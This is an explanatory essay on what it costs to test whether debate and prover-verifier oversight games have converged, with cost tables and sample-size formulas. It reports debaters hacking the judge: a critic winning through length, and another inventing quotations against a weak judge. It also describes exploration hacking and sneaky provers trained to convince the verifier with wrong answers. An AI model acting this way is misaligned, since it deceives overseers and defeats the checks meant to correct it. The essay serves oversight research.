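# The compute cost of checking convergence when language models play oversight games

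## Oversight games and what it means for their training to converge

An oversight game is a method of training language models in which the models argue in front of a judge, and the judge's verdict sets their reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, so a person or model has to score the behaviour. When the output is a long proof or a research report, the scorer may be unable to tell good work from work that only looks good. Oversight games are meant to help by rewarding a second capable model for pointing out flaws. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, the best-known of these games. Prover-verifier games are closely related.

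Most of the benefits researchers hope to get from these games depend on the players being at or near an equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing its own strategy. In practice, training stops when the training curves look flat or the budget runs out. Measuring how far the players then are from equilibrium requires more games or more training, and both take a lot of compute with large models.

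### One debate from start to finish

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model by debate on competition-style mathematics problems. The proposer, Alice, receives a problem, reasons in a private scratchpad, and writes a visible solution that ends in a final answer. The critic, Bob, reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. A weaker model with fixed weights then reads the exchange and judges whether Alice's final answer is correct.

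The researchers sample that ruling eight times. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. Apart from small penalties for overlong critiques and malformed output, the two rewards always sum to one, so any gain for one player is a loss for the other. A single model plays both roles under different prompts, and each training batch updates it on both, which is called self-play. The researchers had the correct answers to all the problems but used them only to measure the effects of debate training, because it is intended for work that has no answer key.

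*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced prover-verifier games, which drop the second debater and train the judge. In OpenAI's version, described in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a prover solves grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. It earns reward in a "helpful" role for solutions that are correct and convincing, and in a "sneaky" role for solutions that are wrong and convincing. A smaller verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using samples from the provers of earlier rounds, and the two models take turns training.

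### Why the arguments need good play on both sides

The case for debate rests on a conjecture by Irving and colleagues that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes two weeks. If the debate had ended before Bob's answer, or if Bob had not known about expedited service, the judge would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason. A debate follows one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and that path is evidence about the whole tree only if both players chose strong moves.

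The formal results also assume optimal play. Irving and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger than what such a judge could check unaided. The theorem does not cover weaker play. Irving and colleagues hoped that near-optimal players would also be honest, sometimes missing an argument but not trying to mislead, and they conceded that this hope "is far from a solid argument".

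Later theory improved the guarantee without removing the condition. *AI safety via debate* allowed the players unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) treats players with limited computation, and shows that for suitable problems the player on the side of the correct answer has an efficient strategy with a guaranteed payoff, whatever the opponent does. Training may still fail to find that strategy. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give a protocol that makes honest play a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best against every opponent. The protocol it improves on, prover-estimator debate, guaranteed only that each dishonest strategy of Alice's has some winning reply, which could depend on her strategy in complicated ways. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be the more stable training target. That seems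 plausible, but their results are proofs, so it remains a prediction about training. In their protocol, a false claim loses only if Bob plays the prescribed strategy, and a Bob that never learned it may let the claim through.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) separates two claims a developer would have to show. The first is that training reached an approximate global equilibrium of the game, and the second is that in any such equilibrium the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases. Tests of convergence bear only on the first claim.

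Buhl and colleagues specify a global equilibrium, in which neither player would do better with any other policy, however different. In a local equilibrium, neither player would do better with a small change. They accept diminishing returns from training, plus a check that outputs look roughly reasonable, as evidence of a local equilibrium, but they admit a major gap in the step from local to global. They worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain high-reward strategies so that training never reinforces them. Such a run would appear to have converged to an outside observer.

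### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

The function u(A, B) gives the proposer's expected payoff when proposer A plays critic B, averaged over the questions in the training distribution and all randomness in the players and the judge. In the debate above, this is Alice's average share of the votes, and Bob's expected payoff is 1 − u(A, B). A and B are policies that determine how the models play every debate, so one lost debate is little evidence of whether either policy could be better.

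A best response to B is the proposer strategy that makes u as large as possible while B stays fixed. A best response to A is the critic strategy that makes u as small as possible. A pair (A, B) is a Nash equilibrium if each is already a best response to the other. To measure how far a pair is from that state, add up what each player could gain by switching. Alice could gain max u(A′, B) − u(A, B), with the maximum over all proposers A′. Bob could gain u(A, B) − min u(A, B′), with the minimum over all critics B′. The term u(A, B) cancels in the sum and leaves

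NashConv(A, B) = max over A′ of u(A′, B) − min over B′ of u(A, B′).

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, divide this quantity by the number of players and call the result exploitability. Both numbers are zero exactly when the pair is an equilibrium. Suppose Alice, the proposer, and Bob, the critic, split the votes evenly in self-play. The best possible proposer would take 60% of the votes against Bob, and the best possible critic would hold Alice to 35%. Alice could therefore gain 0.10 and Bob 0.15, so NashConv is 0.25 and exploitability is 0.125. NashConv can also be calculated as 0.60 − 0.35, without the self-play score, because the players' rewards sum to a constant. In a prover-verifier game they do not, so a tester has to measure each player's gain separately before adding the two.

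In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, and A always plays rock. If B also always plays rock, the best replacement for either player is paper. Replacing A earns A 1, and replacing B leaves A with −1, so NashConv is 1 − (−1) = 2, the largest value the game allows. If B instead picks each move a third of the time, every A′ averages 0 against it. The first term falls to 0 and NashConv falls to 1, all of which comes from A always playing rock.

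| A | B | u(A, B) | Best A′ against B | Worst result for A | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | Always rock | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Always rock | Random | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Random | Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The match result is a tie in every row, though the first pair is as far from equilibrium as possible and the last is at equilibrium.

### Why a flat win rate proves little

If both players now learn through self-play, starting with rock, they both switch to paper because it beats rock, then to scissors because it beats paper, and so on. Every match is a tie, so the win rate stays flat forever, even though NashConv stays at 2 and each version of the player loses to its successor.

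Irving and colleagues describe how debate training could cycle. Both agents learn to be honest and to point out flaws. Once neither lies, they lose the ability to expose lies, so one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why self-play should settle at optimal play, although it had worked well in Go and chess. In a symmetric debate, where one model argues both sides under the same rules, the self-play win rate is one half by construction, apart from any advantage in speaking first. In the asymmetric proposer-critic game, the win rate can change, but it also stays steady whenever Alice's improvements cancel Bob's. Kenton and colleagues make this point about their own runs, which is why they looked beyond the self-play win rate.

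The level at which the win rate settles does not show convergence either. All Nash equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the same expected payoff, a standard result that *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) applies to debate. A win rate that settled at any other level would therefore rule out equilibrium, but nobody knows the equilibrium payoff of a debate before a language-model judge. Even the right level would not establish equilibrium, since the always-rock pair gets the equilibrium payoff, a tie, without being at equilibrium.

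### An opponent found is a lower bound

The maximum and minimum in NashConv are taken over every possible strategy, and no tester can search them all. Computing an exact best response means traversing the whole game tree, and Timbers and colleagues cite a count of roughly 10^160 decision points for one two-player form of poker. Games played in language are even larger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), a 200-token critique can take 10^1000 forms.

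So a tester works with whatever opponents turn up. Call them Â, a proposer found to do well against B, and B̂, a critic found to do well against A. Since Â is one candidate among all proposers, u(Â, B) cannot exceed the maximum. Since B̂ is one candidate among all critics, u(A, B̂) cannot fall below the minimum. Hence

u(Â, B) − u(A, B̂) ≤ NashConv(A, B).

The gap the tester finds is a lower bound on the true gap in expected payoffs, though an estimate from a few noisy games can exceed the true value by chance. For example, if the tester tries only rock and scissors against the always-rock player, the best result is a tie, and the player looks unexploitable even though paper beats it every time.

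An opponent that reliably wins shows that the player is exploitable by at least the margin by which it wins. If a search finds no such opponent, the player may be sound or the search may have been weak, so the result is evidence that no exploit exists only to the extent that there is reason to think the search would have found one. It helps to specify which opponents count. Kirchner and colleagues require only that their verifier withstand provers from the same model family as the helpful prover. This is a more sensible standard than withstanding every conceivable string of text, but the set of such provers is still far too large to enumerate.

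The effort the tester spent looking for an exploit is also worth recording. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. They differ in how much work it takes to learn the exploit.

### Stable play can still be dishonest play

So far, the payoff has been the judge's verdict, and the truth affects it only through the judge. An opponent that wins by fooling the judge is therefore a valid best response, and an equilibrium can consist entirely of players that try to win this way.

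In an extreme case, Bob discovers a style of critique that wins every judge vote no matter what Alice wrote. Then u(A′, B) = 0 for every proposer A′, and no critic can push Alice below 0. NashConv is 0 − 0 = 0, so the pair is in exact equilibrium even though the judge rejects every correct solution. Kenton and colleagues saw something close to this in preliminary runs without a word limit. Bob's critiques grew much longer, the judge favoured length, and Bob won on almost all problems. They did not measure exploitability there, but a low value would not have ruled out this failure. They think judge-hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless the designers restrict the players.

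The inference also fails in the other direction, because an honest, correct Alice may be highly exploitable if the judge is gullible. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and capping its responses at fifty words, Bob began inventing quotations and claiming that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. A tester who trained a critic against an honest Alice with such a judge might find a large gap and blame Alice for the judge's fault. Telling a faulty Alice from a faulty judge takes a separate measurement, such as comparing the judge's verdicts with an answer key on problems that have one.

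Anil and colleagues show that some Nash equilibria of prover-verifier games are useless when the prover and verifier choose strategies simultaneously. If the verifier ignores every message, the prover gains nothing by sending better ones, and if the messages carry no information, the verifier gains nothing by reading them. In theory, these useless equilibria do not arise when the verifier commits to a strategy first, before seeing the problem, and the prover then plays its best response (a Stackelberg equilibrium). Reaching that kind of equilibrium is equivalent to having a verifier that the right prover can convince of every true answer and that no prover can trick. Kirchner and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for idealised provers, but note that they have no formal guarantee of finding such an equilibrium efficiently with neural networks.

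Four kinds of evidence can help show whether training has converged in the judged game. The first is training curves, which every run produces. The second is cross-play, which matches copies of the players saved at different points in training (checkpoints) against each other and can reveal changes that self-play hides. The third is play against stand-in opponents, made without changing any weights, either by prompting a model to attack or by sampling many outputs and keeping the one the judge scores highest. The fourth is play against exploiters trained by reinforcement learning against one frozen player. Buhl and colleagues propose a test of this kind, in which Bob is trained further while Alice stays fixed, to see whether Alice's reward falls.

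## What one judged game and one training run cost

Every test of convergence except reading the training curves needs new games or new training. In rock-paper-scissors, the rules give the payoff of every pair of moves, so a computer can find the best response to a known strategy in microseconds by comparing three averages. Debate has no such payoff table, so a tester has to estimate each payoff by playing and judging many full debates.

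Games played in language take a lot of compute even without a judge. In the word game Adversarial Taboo, an attacker tries to get a defender to say a secret word and the defender tries to guess it, so a simple text check decides who won. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained language models on this game in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* and found it very inefficient to generate new conversations for every update. Instead, they collected games from a frozen copy of the model and trained on those.

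### The tokens in one debate

Providers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Output costs more because a model can read a whole prompt in parallel but writes one token at a time. If the game is part of training, there is a third charge for the tokens used to compute the weight updates. For a game that the players do not learn from,

cost per game = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price + judge votes × cost per vote.

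A model keeps nothing in memory between calls unless the provider stores it, so each turn starts with the model rereading the transcript so far. Suppose a debate has T turns of g tokens each, and every turn also needs q tokens of instructions. The first turn reads q tokens, the second q + g, the third q + 2g, and so on. Over the whole debate,

output = Tg, and input = Tq + gT(T − 1)/2.

The number of tokens written grows in proportion to the number of turns, and the number read grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. With 768 tokens a turn and 200 tokens of instructions, the players in a two-turn debate write 1,536 tokens and read 1,168. In an eight-turn debate they write 6,144 and read 23,104, which is four times the writing and about twenty times the reading. Private reasoning slows the growth in reading a little, since the other player never reads it.

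### A published estimate for a small model

Wells and colleagues (2026), whose debate experiments Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, published a rough cost estimate for their own training. Their debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an openly available model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. In the longer of their two protocols, a debate on a mathematics problem consisted of six texts of up to 768 tokens each: Alice's private reasoning, her solution, Bob's private reasoning, his critique, Alice's rebuttal and Bob's final response.

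Six full-length pieces come to about 4,500 output tokens. The input for each new piece included, on average, two earlier pieces and about 200 tokens of instructions, or roughly 1,750 tokens a call and 10,000 a debate. To update the weights, the training software processes each player's record of the debate. Wells and colleagues counted 3,500 tokens for Alice and 4,200 for Bob, and rounded the total to 8,000.

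| | Tokens per debate | Price per million | Cost per debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 10,000 | $0.12 | $0.00120 |
| Output | 4,500 | $0.30 | $0.00135 |
| Training | 8,000 | $0.36 | $0.00288 |

A debate played without training therefore costs about $0.0026, and a training debate about $0.0054. Each training step used 512 debates. These were eight debates on each of 64 questions, so that the algorithm could compare a player's reward with the average over eight attempts at the same question. Wells and colleagues put the price at around $2.50 a step, or $250 for a run of 100 steps. (The figures in the table give $2.78 and $278, which is close enough for an estimate of this kind.)

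One training run costs $250, about as much as 98,000 debates played without training. The run includes 51,200 debates, so the weight updates only about double the price of each game. A trained exploiter costs more than a small cross-play test mostly because training the exploiter takes tens of thousands of games.

These estimates are easy to get wrong. Wells and colleagues' first attempts were too low by about a factor of ten because they ignored the eight debates per question. They also warn that comparing four set-ups with three repeats each can cost $3,000 overnight.

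### Adding the judge

The estimate of 10,000 input tokens and 4,500 output tokens covers only what the debaters read and write, not the judge. The weaker of the two judges Wells and colleagues used was Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. If it read the four visible pieces and short instructions, each vote would take up to about 3,300 input tokens. A copy of the January 2026 price list on SkillsMP gives $0.13 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens for Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size. At those prices, a vote with no written reasoning costs about $0.0004, which adds 17% to the price of the debate.

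At this price, the eight votes per debate that Kenton and colleagues use would cost $0.0034 if each were paid for separately, which is more than the debate itself and would bring the judged game to about $0.006. If the judge also wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, the eight votes would cost $0.005. Even a cheap judge can make up most of the cost when the tester samples it many times. The votes cost less if the judge's server processes the transcript once and samples all eight verdicts from it.

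### Prices in late 2026

Wells and colleagues trained through Tinker, a paid service for training openly available models. According to Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, Tinker retired both the debater and the weaker judge in June 2026. The debater's closest current relative is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which costs $0.45 per million tokens for input, $1.335 for output and $1.177 for training. With the same token counts, a debate without training would now cost about $0.0105 and the 100-step run about $1,020. Both are roughly four times the earlier price, so the ratio between them has barely changed, and the run still costs as much as about 97,000 debates.

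Prices for commercial models cover a much wider range. The table below combines that Tinker price with list prices from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*, all in dollars per million tokens. The last column shows the price of 1,000 debates of the size Wells and colleagues used, excluding the judge and any discount.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | 1,000 debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
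| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | $0.45 | $0.09 | $1.335 | $11 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $130 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $260 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | $260 |

A thousand short debates between copies of either of the two most expensive models cost about as much as Wells and colleagues' entire training run. A developer testing its own model pays for chips and electricity instead of list prices, so these numbers are better for comparing tests than for predicting a developer's bill.

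### What makes games more expensive

Hidden reasoning can change the cost more than any other part of the game's design. Kenton and colleagues think that Wells and colleagues capped it at 768 tokens to weaken a model that could already solve the problems easily. Normal budgets are much larger. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) allowed 12,288 tokens for thinking and 2,048 for the solution in most of their experiments, and up to 32,768 in some.

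In an example two-turn debate, Alice writes a 2,048-token solution and Bob writes a critique of about 200 tokens. Each player also uses 12,288 tokens of reasoning, which brings the total they write to roughly 26,800 tokens, six times as many as in Wells and colleagues' six-piece debate. The game costs $0.037 with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and $1.09 with Claude Fable 5.2. Nearly all of the cost is for output tokens, so shortening the transcript or the instructions would save very little.

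Tools add fees and, more importantly, many input tokens. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches and bills the search results as input tokens, both in that turn and in later ones. It estimates that a typical research paper in PDF form takes 125,000 tokens. Reading one with Claude Opus 5.5 costs $0.50, almost as much as four of the short debates in the table. If the judge also needs the paper to check a quotation, every judge vote adds the cost of reading it. For debaters that run code, OpenAI charges between $0.03 and $1.92 for a 20-minute session, depending on memory.

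Larger models cost more per token, but total parameter count is a poor guide to how much more. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and Thinking Machines prices these by the parameters used. Qwen3.8-27B uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token, and its output costs over four times as much as that of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses 3 billion of its 35 billion. Kimi-K3.1-Pro, at the top of the list, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, and the 100-step run would cost about $21,900 with this model.

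Long transcripts can also raise the price per token of training. On Tinker, training Kimi-K2.6 costs $4.84 per million tokens with a context of up to 32,000 tokens and $15.40 with a context of up to 128,000. The longer context doesn't change the price of reading or writing tokens.

A larger model may still need less compute to reach a given level of skill. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) highlights a result from Khatri and colleagues in which a large mixture-of-experts model matched and then passed an 8-billion-parameter model on problem-solving, using one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This is a reason to consider larger models as exploiters, though learning to beat one particular opponent may scale differently.

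### What makes them cheaper

Anthropic charges half price for both input and output on batch jobs, which return their results later instead of immediately, and OpenAI also has a half-price tier. Batching works well for cross-play because thousands of debates can go through the queue together, although each debate must go through once per turn, since Bob cannot start until Alice has finished. Training is harder to batch because each update changes the model that plays the next set of games, so slow batches would leave the training hardware idle.

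With prompt caching, the provider stores text it has already processed and charges less when another request begins with the same text. On Claude Opus 5.5, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each later reading costs 0.05 times the normal price. Caching lowers the input cost of eight judge votes on a 3,300-token transcript from $0.106 to $0.021, and the batch discount lowers it further. Judge votes are ideal for caching because all eight prompts are identical. The two debaters have different instructions and private reasoning, so they can share stored text only if the common part of the transcript comes first in the prompt. Caching does not reduce the cost of output, which is most of the bill when players reason at length.

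Training costs also depend on how much of the model changes. All the Tinker run prices above are for training low-rank adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Kenton and colleagues updated every weight in their model, which takes more memory and arithmetic per training token. The games cost about the same to play either way. In Wells and colleagues' estimate, they make up nearly half of the bill, so even free weight updates would cut the price of a run by only a little over half.

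### The price of cross-play and of trained exploiters

A cross-play test fills in a table whose rows are saved proposers and whose columns are saved critics. Each cell is one pairing, and

cost of cross-play = cells × games per cell × cost per game.

Playing ten proposer checkpoints against ten critic checkpoints, with 200 games per pairing, takes 20,000 games. In Wells and colleagues' set-up, the debaters' tokens would cost about $51, or $119 with eight separately priced judge votes on each game. Before judging, the same games would cost $210 with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and $5,200 with Claude Fable 5.2. Doubling the number of checkpoints in each role quadruples the cost.

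If Alice speaks only once, before Bob, her solution cannot depend on which critic she faces. A tester can then generate each proposer's solutions once and give the same ones to all ten critics. This saves most of the compute used for Alice's turns, which is large when she reasons at length. However, every cell in a row then depends on the same solutions, so an unlucky sample affects the whole row.

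For trained exploiters, it is easiest to express the cost relative to the original run. Let R be the cost of that run, and suppose each exploiter trains for a fraction f of its steps. Testing both roles, with s random seeds (independent repeats of the training) against each of k checkpoints, takes 2sk exploiter runs. The bill is at most

2 × f × s × k × R.

Training three full-length exploiter seeds for each role against the final checkpoint gives f = 1, s = 3 and k = 1, so the test costs up to six times as much as the training it checks. Wells and colleagues would spend up to $1,500 to test a $250 run. Cutting each exploiter to a tenth of the original steps lowers the limit to $150. Repeating those short runs at each of ten checkpoints raises it back to $1,500.

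The compute needed is usually below this limit, because self-play updates the model on both players' tokens and an exploiter run updates it on only one player's. With Wells and colleagues' token counts, training one full-length exploiter for each role takes about 1.5 times the compute of the original run in total, instead of twice, and the six-run test takes about 4.4 times. Smaller batches might reduce the compute further. Kenton and colleagues use roughly half of each batch to train Alice and half to train Bob, so an exploiter learning a single role could get the same amount of training per step from half as many rollouts.

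The formula is no longer an upper limit if the exploiter plays longer games, reasons for longer or gets more judge votes than the original players did. It also leaves out runs that crash and runs spent finding a workable learning rate. Both are common in reinforcement learning, and a tester who expects them should add their compute separately.

### The same tests on a large run

A research group could afford even six times the cost of a $250 run. At larger scale, Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips for their study. Single experiments took up to 16,000 GPU-hours, and the longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps over 100,000 GPU-hours. These were single-player runs on problems with checkable answers, with no opponent or language-model judge to run. Khatri and colleagues also cite 100,000 hours on older H800 chips for DeepSeek-R1-Zero,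 an early reasoning model, and a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3.

Converting GPU-hours to dollars is imprecise because rental prices vary widely. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200, the closest listed match for the chips in that study, at $9.52 an hour in late November 2026. It puts the newer B300 at $10.85, but an index in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* had it a third lower, at $7.19, at about the same time. If the B200's price is equally uncertain, repeating the 100,000-hour run would cost about $630,000 to $950,000.

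If a developer had used that much compute on an oversight game, training three full-length exploiters for each role would take up to 600,000 GPU-hours, or between $3.8 million and $5.7 million. That is more compute than Khatri and colleagues used for their whole study. At this scale, a developer will most want to reduce f, but it is hard to know how much a short run misses.

Khatri and colleagues offer a possible way to estimate it. They found that reward on held-out problems followed an S-shaped curve as compute C increased,

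reward = r₀ + (r_max − r₀) / (1 + (C_half / C)^b),

where r₀ is the starting reward, r_max is the ceiling, C_half is the compute at which training has made half of its total gain, and b controls how steep the curve is. They fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the second 50,000. An exploiter trained against a frozen player and a frozen judge also faces a fixed task, so its reward might follow a similar curve. A developer could then stop halfway and estimate where the exploiter was heading.

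Khatri and colleagues found that some training methods that looked better at small budgets had lower ceilings at large ones, so the exploiter that leads after a short run may not end up the strongest. A projected reward is also only a forecast, so a developer who stops early still has to take the lower bound on exploitability from the exploiter trained so far.

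## How noise in judged outcomes sets the number of games

Suppose Alice takes 54% of the votes in 100 games against one critic and 49% in 100 games against another. The second critic may be stronger, or it may have had easier questions, written a few lucky critiques or received a few lucky votes. With one vote per game, Alice's vote shares against two equally strong critics would differ by five points or more almost half the time, and this noise determines how many games a test needs.

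### Three sources of variance

Alice does better on some questions than on others. On any one question, the players write something different each time. On any one finished game, the judge's votes can differ. Call the variances from these sources σ_q², σ_g² and σ_v², for question, generation and vote. If a tester uses Q questions, plays G games on each and takes V votes on each game, Alice's win rate (her average share of the votes) has variance

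variance = σ_q²/Q + σ_g²/(QG) + σ_v²/(QGV).

The square root of this total is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured win rate and the true one. Adding questions shrinks all three terms, while adding votes shrinks only the last. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the two-term version for ordinary benchmarks, where only questions and answers vary, and sampling the judge adds the third term.

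When each vote counts as 1 for Alice or 0 for Bob, the three variances add up to p(1 − p), where p is Alice's overall win rate. At a 50% win rate, the total is 0.25. The examples below split it into 0.09 for questions, 0.08 for generation and 0.08 for votes. These values are illustrative, and a tester has to measure the real ones.

Published measurements of vote noise vary a lot. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority verdict for that pair. If every pair had that rate, the vote variance would be 0.136 × 0.864, or about 0.12. The actual variance was lower because the verdicts were nearly unanimous on half the pairs and split almost evenly on a few. The study covered only 29 tasks, with closely matched answers. The answers appeared in random order, so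 some of the disagreement comes from a bias toward whichever answer came first.

In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on a set of open-ended conversations gave the same verdict in all three runs 61.3% of the time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small open models that scored single responses gave exactly the same score again in 97.3% and 92.3% of cases. Judge noise seems to depend heavily on the task, so it's risky to use a figure measured on a different one.

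A tester can estimate all three variances from a pilot, which could consist of four games on each of 50 questions, with four votes on each game. The spread of votes within a game gives σ_v². The spread of game averages within a question, minus the part that vote noise explains, gives σ_g². The spread of question averages, minus the part that game and vote noise explain, gives σ_q². With only one vote per game, the tester can't separate vote noise from generation noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) used three runs of each judgment for the same reason. Pilot estimates are still rough. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026), which studies how to spend a budget on repeated runs of search agents, cites earlier work in which predictions from a pilot depended noticeably on the pilot sample.

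### How many games a gap requires

By convention, a test should have at most a 5% chance of reporting a gap that isn't there (5% significance) and at least an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the size the tester cares about (80% power). For a normal distribution, these requirements correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors. Near a 50% win rate, a game with one vote on its own question has variance 0.25, so the difference between two averages of n games has variance 0.5/n. The gap δ must therefore be

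δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.5/n), which gives n = 3.92/δ².

| Gap to detect | Games per side | Total games |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | about 390 | about 780 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 | about 3,140 |
| 2 points | about 9,800 | about 19,600 |

"Per side" means for each of the two win rates. Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of games needed. The 200 games per pairing in the earlier cross-play example have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 14 points and will miss most smaller gaps. Detecting a two-point gap would cost about $60 with the small models Wells and colleagues used. With Claude Fable 5.2, it would cost about $5,100, not counting judging.

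The required number of games halves when the tester compares one measured win rate with a value known in advance, such as the 50% that two equal players would get in a symmetric debate. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses a slightly stricter formula for this case, n = 2.63/δ², which gives a 90% chance of detection. By that formula, detecting that one chatbot beats another 56% of the time takes about 731 judgments. If a tester has only 500 and finds no difference, the paper recommends attributing the result to too few judgments instead of concluding that the two are equal.

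The same caution applies to a failed search for an exploit. Suppose a new critic does exactly as well as the old one over 390 games each. The 95% confidence interval for the difference still runs from −7 to +7 points, so the new critic could be several points better. Readers can see this possibility from the interval, but would miss it if the report said only "no significant difference".

### How many votes to buy for each game

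Extra votes are often cheaper than extra games, but beyond some point they add little. Let c_g be the cost of playing one game and c_v the cost of one vote. Suppose for now that question noise cancels because both sides of the comparison use the same questions. For a fixed budget, the variance of the result is then proportional to

(c_g + V × c_v) × (σ_g² + σ_v²/V).

The first factor is the cost of a game with V votes, and the second is the variance such a game contributes. Multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on V. One grows with V, the other shrinks, and the total is lowest where they are equal:

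V = √[(c_g / c_v) × (σ_v² / σ_g²)].

In the short debates described earlier, a game uses about six times as much compute as a vote from the low-compute judge. If vote and generation variances are equal, the best number of votes per game is √6, or about 2.4, and two and three votes are equally good. For the same precision, one vote per game would take 17% more compute than two or three, and eight votes would take 31% more. If long private reasoning makes a game use a hundred times as much compute as a vote, the best number rises to ten. If every game uses a new question and question noise does not cancel, σ_q² is added to σ_g² in the denominator, and the best number for the short debates falls below two. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a comparable rule for dividing a fixed number of judge calls between more items and more repeats.

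These numbers are much lower than the 11 votes Yagubyan recommends, because the goals differ. Yagubyan wanted the majority verdict on each pair to match the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) likewise distributes judge calls to limit the worst error on any single item. A tester who measures an average win rate can tolerate noise in individual games, because it averages out over hundreds of them.

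The tester can safely change the number of votes only if a player's payoff is its share of the votes, as in the training runs of Kenton and colleagues. If each vote has a 60% chance of going to Alice, her expected share is 0.6 however many votes the tester takes. But if the majority decides the game, she wins 60% of the time with one vote and 75% with eleven, so the tester has to keep the number used in training.

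A judge that gives its verdict without first writing any reasoning needs only one call. It assigns a probability to each possible answer, and Miller recommends reading that probability instead of sampling a verdict. This removes vote noise completely, but it doesn't work for a judge that reasons first, because each sampled chain of reasoning may lead to a different verdict.

Miller warns against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. If a judge that votes immediately gives Alice 60% of its votes, it would give her all of them at temperature zero. The votes would agree, but only because her payoff had changed from 0.6 to 1.

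### Errors that more votes do not remove

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, the judge that more often repeated its own judgments agreed less with human ratings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates noise that shrinks with more items, prompt variants or repeated runs from the effects of the chosen model, temperature and scoring method, which don't shrink. Those effects can be very large. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), fixed differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in scores on one standard benchmark.

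For someone who wants to know how good an answer is, these differences are errors, and averaging over several judges may reduce them. However, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested panels of three to seven language-model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* and found no significant gain in accuracy from any way of combining them.

In an oversight game, however, the frozen judge's biases are part of the rules, so exploitability includes whatever a player can gain from them. If the test added a second judge to cancel those biases, it would measure the exploitability of a game the players never trained on.

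### Swapping in a cheaper judge

Replacing the judge with one that uses less compute changes the game, even if both judges usually agree. Carro and colleagues found that reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although the drop was not quite statistically significant.

Checking convergence may also take more games when the judge is weaker. Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, had seven judges score tournaments between the same four debaters, with 300 debates per debater in each tournament. Six judges produced the same ranking, but by different margins. With GPT-4o as judge, the best debater won 215 times and the worst 68, while with Llama 3.1 8B the counts were 167 and 127. The gap shrank from 49 percentage points to 13, and detecting the smaller gap takes at least 13 times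 as many games. The seventh judge, Mistral 7B, often failed to give its verdict in the required format, so the software awarded those wins to the same side by default, and all four debaters ended up within two wins of each other. A tester using such a judge would find no exploit, however many games the budget allowed.
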